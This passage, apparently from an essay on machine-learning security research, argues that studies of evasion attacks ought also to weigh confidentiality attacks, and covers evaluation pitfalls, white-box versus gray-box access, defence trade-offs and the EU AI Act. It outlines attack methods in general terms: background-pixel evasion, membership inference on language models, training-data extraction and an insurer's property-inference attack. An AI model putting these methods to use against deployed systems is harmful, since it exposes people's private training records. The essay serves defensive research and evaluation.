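According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had together shown by July 2018 that 18 defences were less robust than their developers had reported. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says that other researchers quickly found that the evaluations of most proposed defences were incorrect or incomplete. In 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that many evaluations still lacked rigour.

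Some bad evaluations are recognisable from their results alone. Suppose a paper reports 60% robust accuracy against a white-box attacker but only 50% against a black-box attacker. The white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can, so the true accuracy against the white-box attacker cannot be higher. The white-box attack must have missed some errors. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion and recommend checking for it. A paper can pass this check and still be wrong, since both attacks may have been too weak.

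Even a correct measurement may cover too few kinds of attack. Goodfellow and two colleagues intended the bounded version of evasion as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on Madry and colleagues' defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had managed to break within its bound. They ignored the bound but changed only background pixels, so every digit stayed legible. The defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, which used no knowledge of the model, they drew a line across each image at a random angle and needed a median of six queries to cause an error.

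Limiting a study to integrity still has one advantage, which is that a successful attack is easier to verify. Once an attacker has found an adversarial example, anyone can run the model on it and see the wrong label. In a membership inference attack, a single correct guess about whether an example was in the training data does not show that the attack works, because random guessing would be right half the time. Researchers need many guesses and a fair set of non-members.

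This difference is specific to membership inference, however. If a language model outputs a long, unusual passage from its training data, a researcher with access to the data can confirm the match directly. A researcher can measure how closely a stolen classifier resembles the original just by comparing the two models' predictions on the same images. A researcher who wanted to study confidentiality without the difficulties that Meeus and colleagues describe could choose training data extraction or model stealing.

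Integrity is also harder to measure in language models, so someone who moves to them from image classifiers will have more trouble measuring both kinds of attack. It is reasonable to choose a first experiment because its results are easy to measure, but that doesn't show which attack does more harm.

### An experiment with nothing left to hide

Many studies of evasion test a white-box attacker on a standard collection of images. The attacker already has the model's parameters, and anyone can download the images, so there may seem to be nothing left for a confidentiality attack to reveal. None of the papers discussed here gives this as a reason for leaving out confidentiality, but it is a natural one for anyone who has run such an experiment.

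The argument holds for the model itself, because an attacker who already has the parameters has no need to extract them. Papernot and colleagues say that extracting the parameters becomes a valid goal in black-box attacks because the attacker doesn't know them.

But an attacker can know a model and its parameters without knowing its training data, which Vassilev and colleagues list as an example of gray-box access. Someone who downloads an open language model normally has this kind of access if the developer has not released the data. Cooper and colleagues extracted long passages of books from such models.

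An attacker with the parameters may find out more. Most membership inference attacks on language models use only the probabilities the model gives each token. *AttenMIA* (2026) instead uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on other tokens. The attack assumes that a model processes text differently if it was trained on that text. *AttenMIA* reports much better results than attacks based on output confidence, though this comparison too depends on a fair set of non-members.

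The parameters can also reveal facts about the training set as a whole. Papernot and colleagues describe an attack by Ateniese and colleagues that infers such facts. Suppose an insurer has the hospital's classifier and wants to know whether most of its training X-rays came from smokers. The insurer builds many data sets, half of them mostly from smokers, and trains a model on each with the hospital's training method. It then trains another classifier, which takes a model as input, to tell the two groups of models apart. Finally, it applies this classifier to the hospital's model to infer which group it resembles, without having to identify any patient.

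Some definitions of white-box access do include knowledge of the training data, such as the one in NIST's taxonomy and the one that Zhang and colleagues use. Membership inference would then be pointless, since the attacker could look for the customer's X-ray in the training set.

But that follows from the definition and does not mean the records are safe. An attacker with full knowledge is the worst case for integrity, but a worst-case test of confidentiality has to withhold the secret that the attacker is after. In the worst case, the insurer would know the parameters of the hospital's model, the training method and every other record in the training set, and would have to work out only whether its customer's X-ray was there too. Differential privacy gives a guarantee against such an attacker because it compares training sets that differ in one record.

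Researchers can also test for leakage when the benchmark images are public. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Carlini and colleagues, the attacker could see all the images but had to infer which half the researchers had used for training. Public data make it easier to check the attacker's answers. A researcher who has trained a white-box model for an evasion study could use the same images and much of the same code for a leakage test.

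When a university trains a model on photographs of trucks, nobody is harmed if an attacker finds out which photographs it used, or if the model calls a truck a cat. In both cases, the experiment stands in for a system that matters, such as the hospital's classifier, whose training records are secret.

### Separate remedies

The last argument is that researchers can divide the work. Developers protect integrity with measures such as checking their training data and adversarial training, and they protect confidentiality with access controls and differential privacy. If these defences are separate, different researchers can develop them, and those who study evasion can leave leakage to privacy specialists.

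Papernot and colleagues make part of this argument when they leave protection of the training stage to access control. They don't extend it to the finished model, and their survey covers membership inference and model extraction as attacks that work through ordinary queries.

Access control can't stop those attacks, because the attacker may be an authorised customer. Vassilev and colleagues point out that secure computation can't stop them either, because it protects the records only during training.

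Differential privacy does limit such leaks, but it can make the model less accurate. Papernot and colleagues describe a version that adds noise to the model's answers instead of to its training. The more queries the model answers, the more noise each answer needs, so the hospital would have to accept less accurate diagnoses as more people used its service. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on clean inputs. A hospital can tolerate only a limited loss of accuracy, so it has to decide how much to give up for each defence.

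A theorem in the survey by Papernot and colleagues suggests another connection. Let $L$ be the lowest average loss that a family of models can reach when there is no attacker, and let $q$ be the probability that an attacker is present. Suppose the attack is strong enough to raise the loss by at least $\alpha$ even for the best model in the family that a developer could train against it. Then every model in the family has

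$$\text{average loss} \ge L + q\alpha$$

If $L = 0.20$, $q = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss is at least 0.25. A second theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a developer can get below this limit by switching to a richer family of models, such as larger neural networks, if the attack is designed for the simpler family. If the richer family lowers the loss by 0.04 in every situation, the developer can reduce the loss to about 0.21.

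Papernot and colleagues warn that a more complex model may overfit without enough training data. Their concern is accuracy, but overfitting is also a common cause of membership leakage. If a hospital with few patients chose a larger model to resist evasion, it might make it easier for the insurer to learn whether its customer's record was in the training data. The theorem doesn't imply that it would, and larger models don't always leak more.

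Song and colleagues observed such a side effect when adversarial training made membership inference easier. The remedies for integrity and confidentiality attacks are therefore not separate for studies that propose a defence.

The argument is stronger for studies that only present an attack. A researcher who finds a new way to alter X-rays has not changed the hospital's model, so the model's training data are no more exposed than before. Asking every such researcher to run a membership inference test would add work and reveal little about the new attack.

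Berghoff and colleagues conclude that attackers who adapt may circumvent any single published defence against AI-specific attacks. They recommend combining several measures at different levels rather than proposing a new defence. This is sensible advice for integrity, but each added defence is another that could increase leakage. A developer who follows the advice should therefore test for leakage, even in an application where integrity matters most.

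### What a limited study may claim

A study limited to integrity can make precise claims. For example, researchers might report that their classifier keeps 70% accuracy against AutoAttack when no colour value changes by more than 8/255. Other researchers can check this result or try to lower the accuracy with a stronger attack. Calling the classifier "secure" would imply that it also resists leaks, theft and larger changes to the image, none of which the study tested.

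Researchers who justify their work by security should also connect the attack to a real system. Gilmer and colleagues recommend describing at least one such system and saying what its attacker can submit. If a defence lowers accuracy on clean inputs, they want researchers to explain why the application can tolerate the loss. In a comparison they reproduce, one defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and used the specific attack considered. Researchers who believe that attacks are that common in a particular application should give evidence.

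The wording of the restriction matters. Readers can assess the claim "We study integrity because it is the most relevant threat to automated driving" and see that it may not apply to a hospital. "We study integrity because confidentiality is harder to measure" is also acceptable if true of the models in question. "We assume a white-box attacker, so confidentiality does not arise" is wrong unless the attacker also has the training data. Researchers who propose a defence should test its effect on leakage or state that they have not.

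A company that sells an AI system may need evidence about both kinds of attack. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, which the article lists without ranking.

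The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a 2026 article in the National Law Review.

The words "where appropriate" seem to allow the relevance argument. The developer of a traffic-sign classifier trained on public photographs might reasonably do less about membership inference than a hospital. But the hospital could not use a robust accuracy of 70% to show that it had dealt with confidentiality attacks. It would need a separate test of whether someone with a patient's old X-ray could find out that the patient was in the training set.
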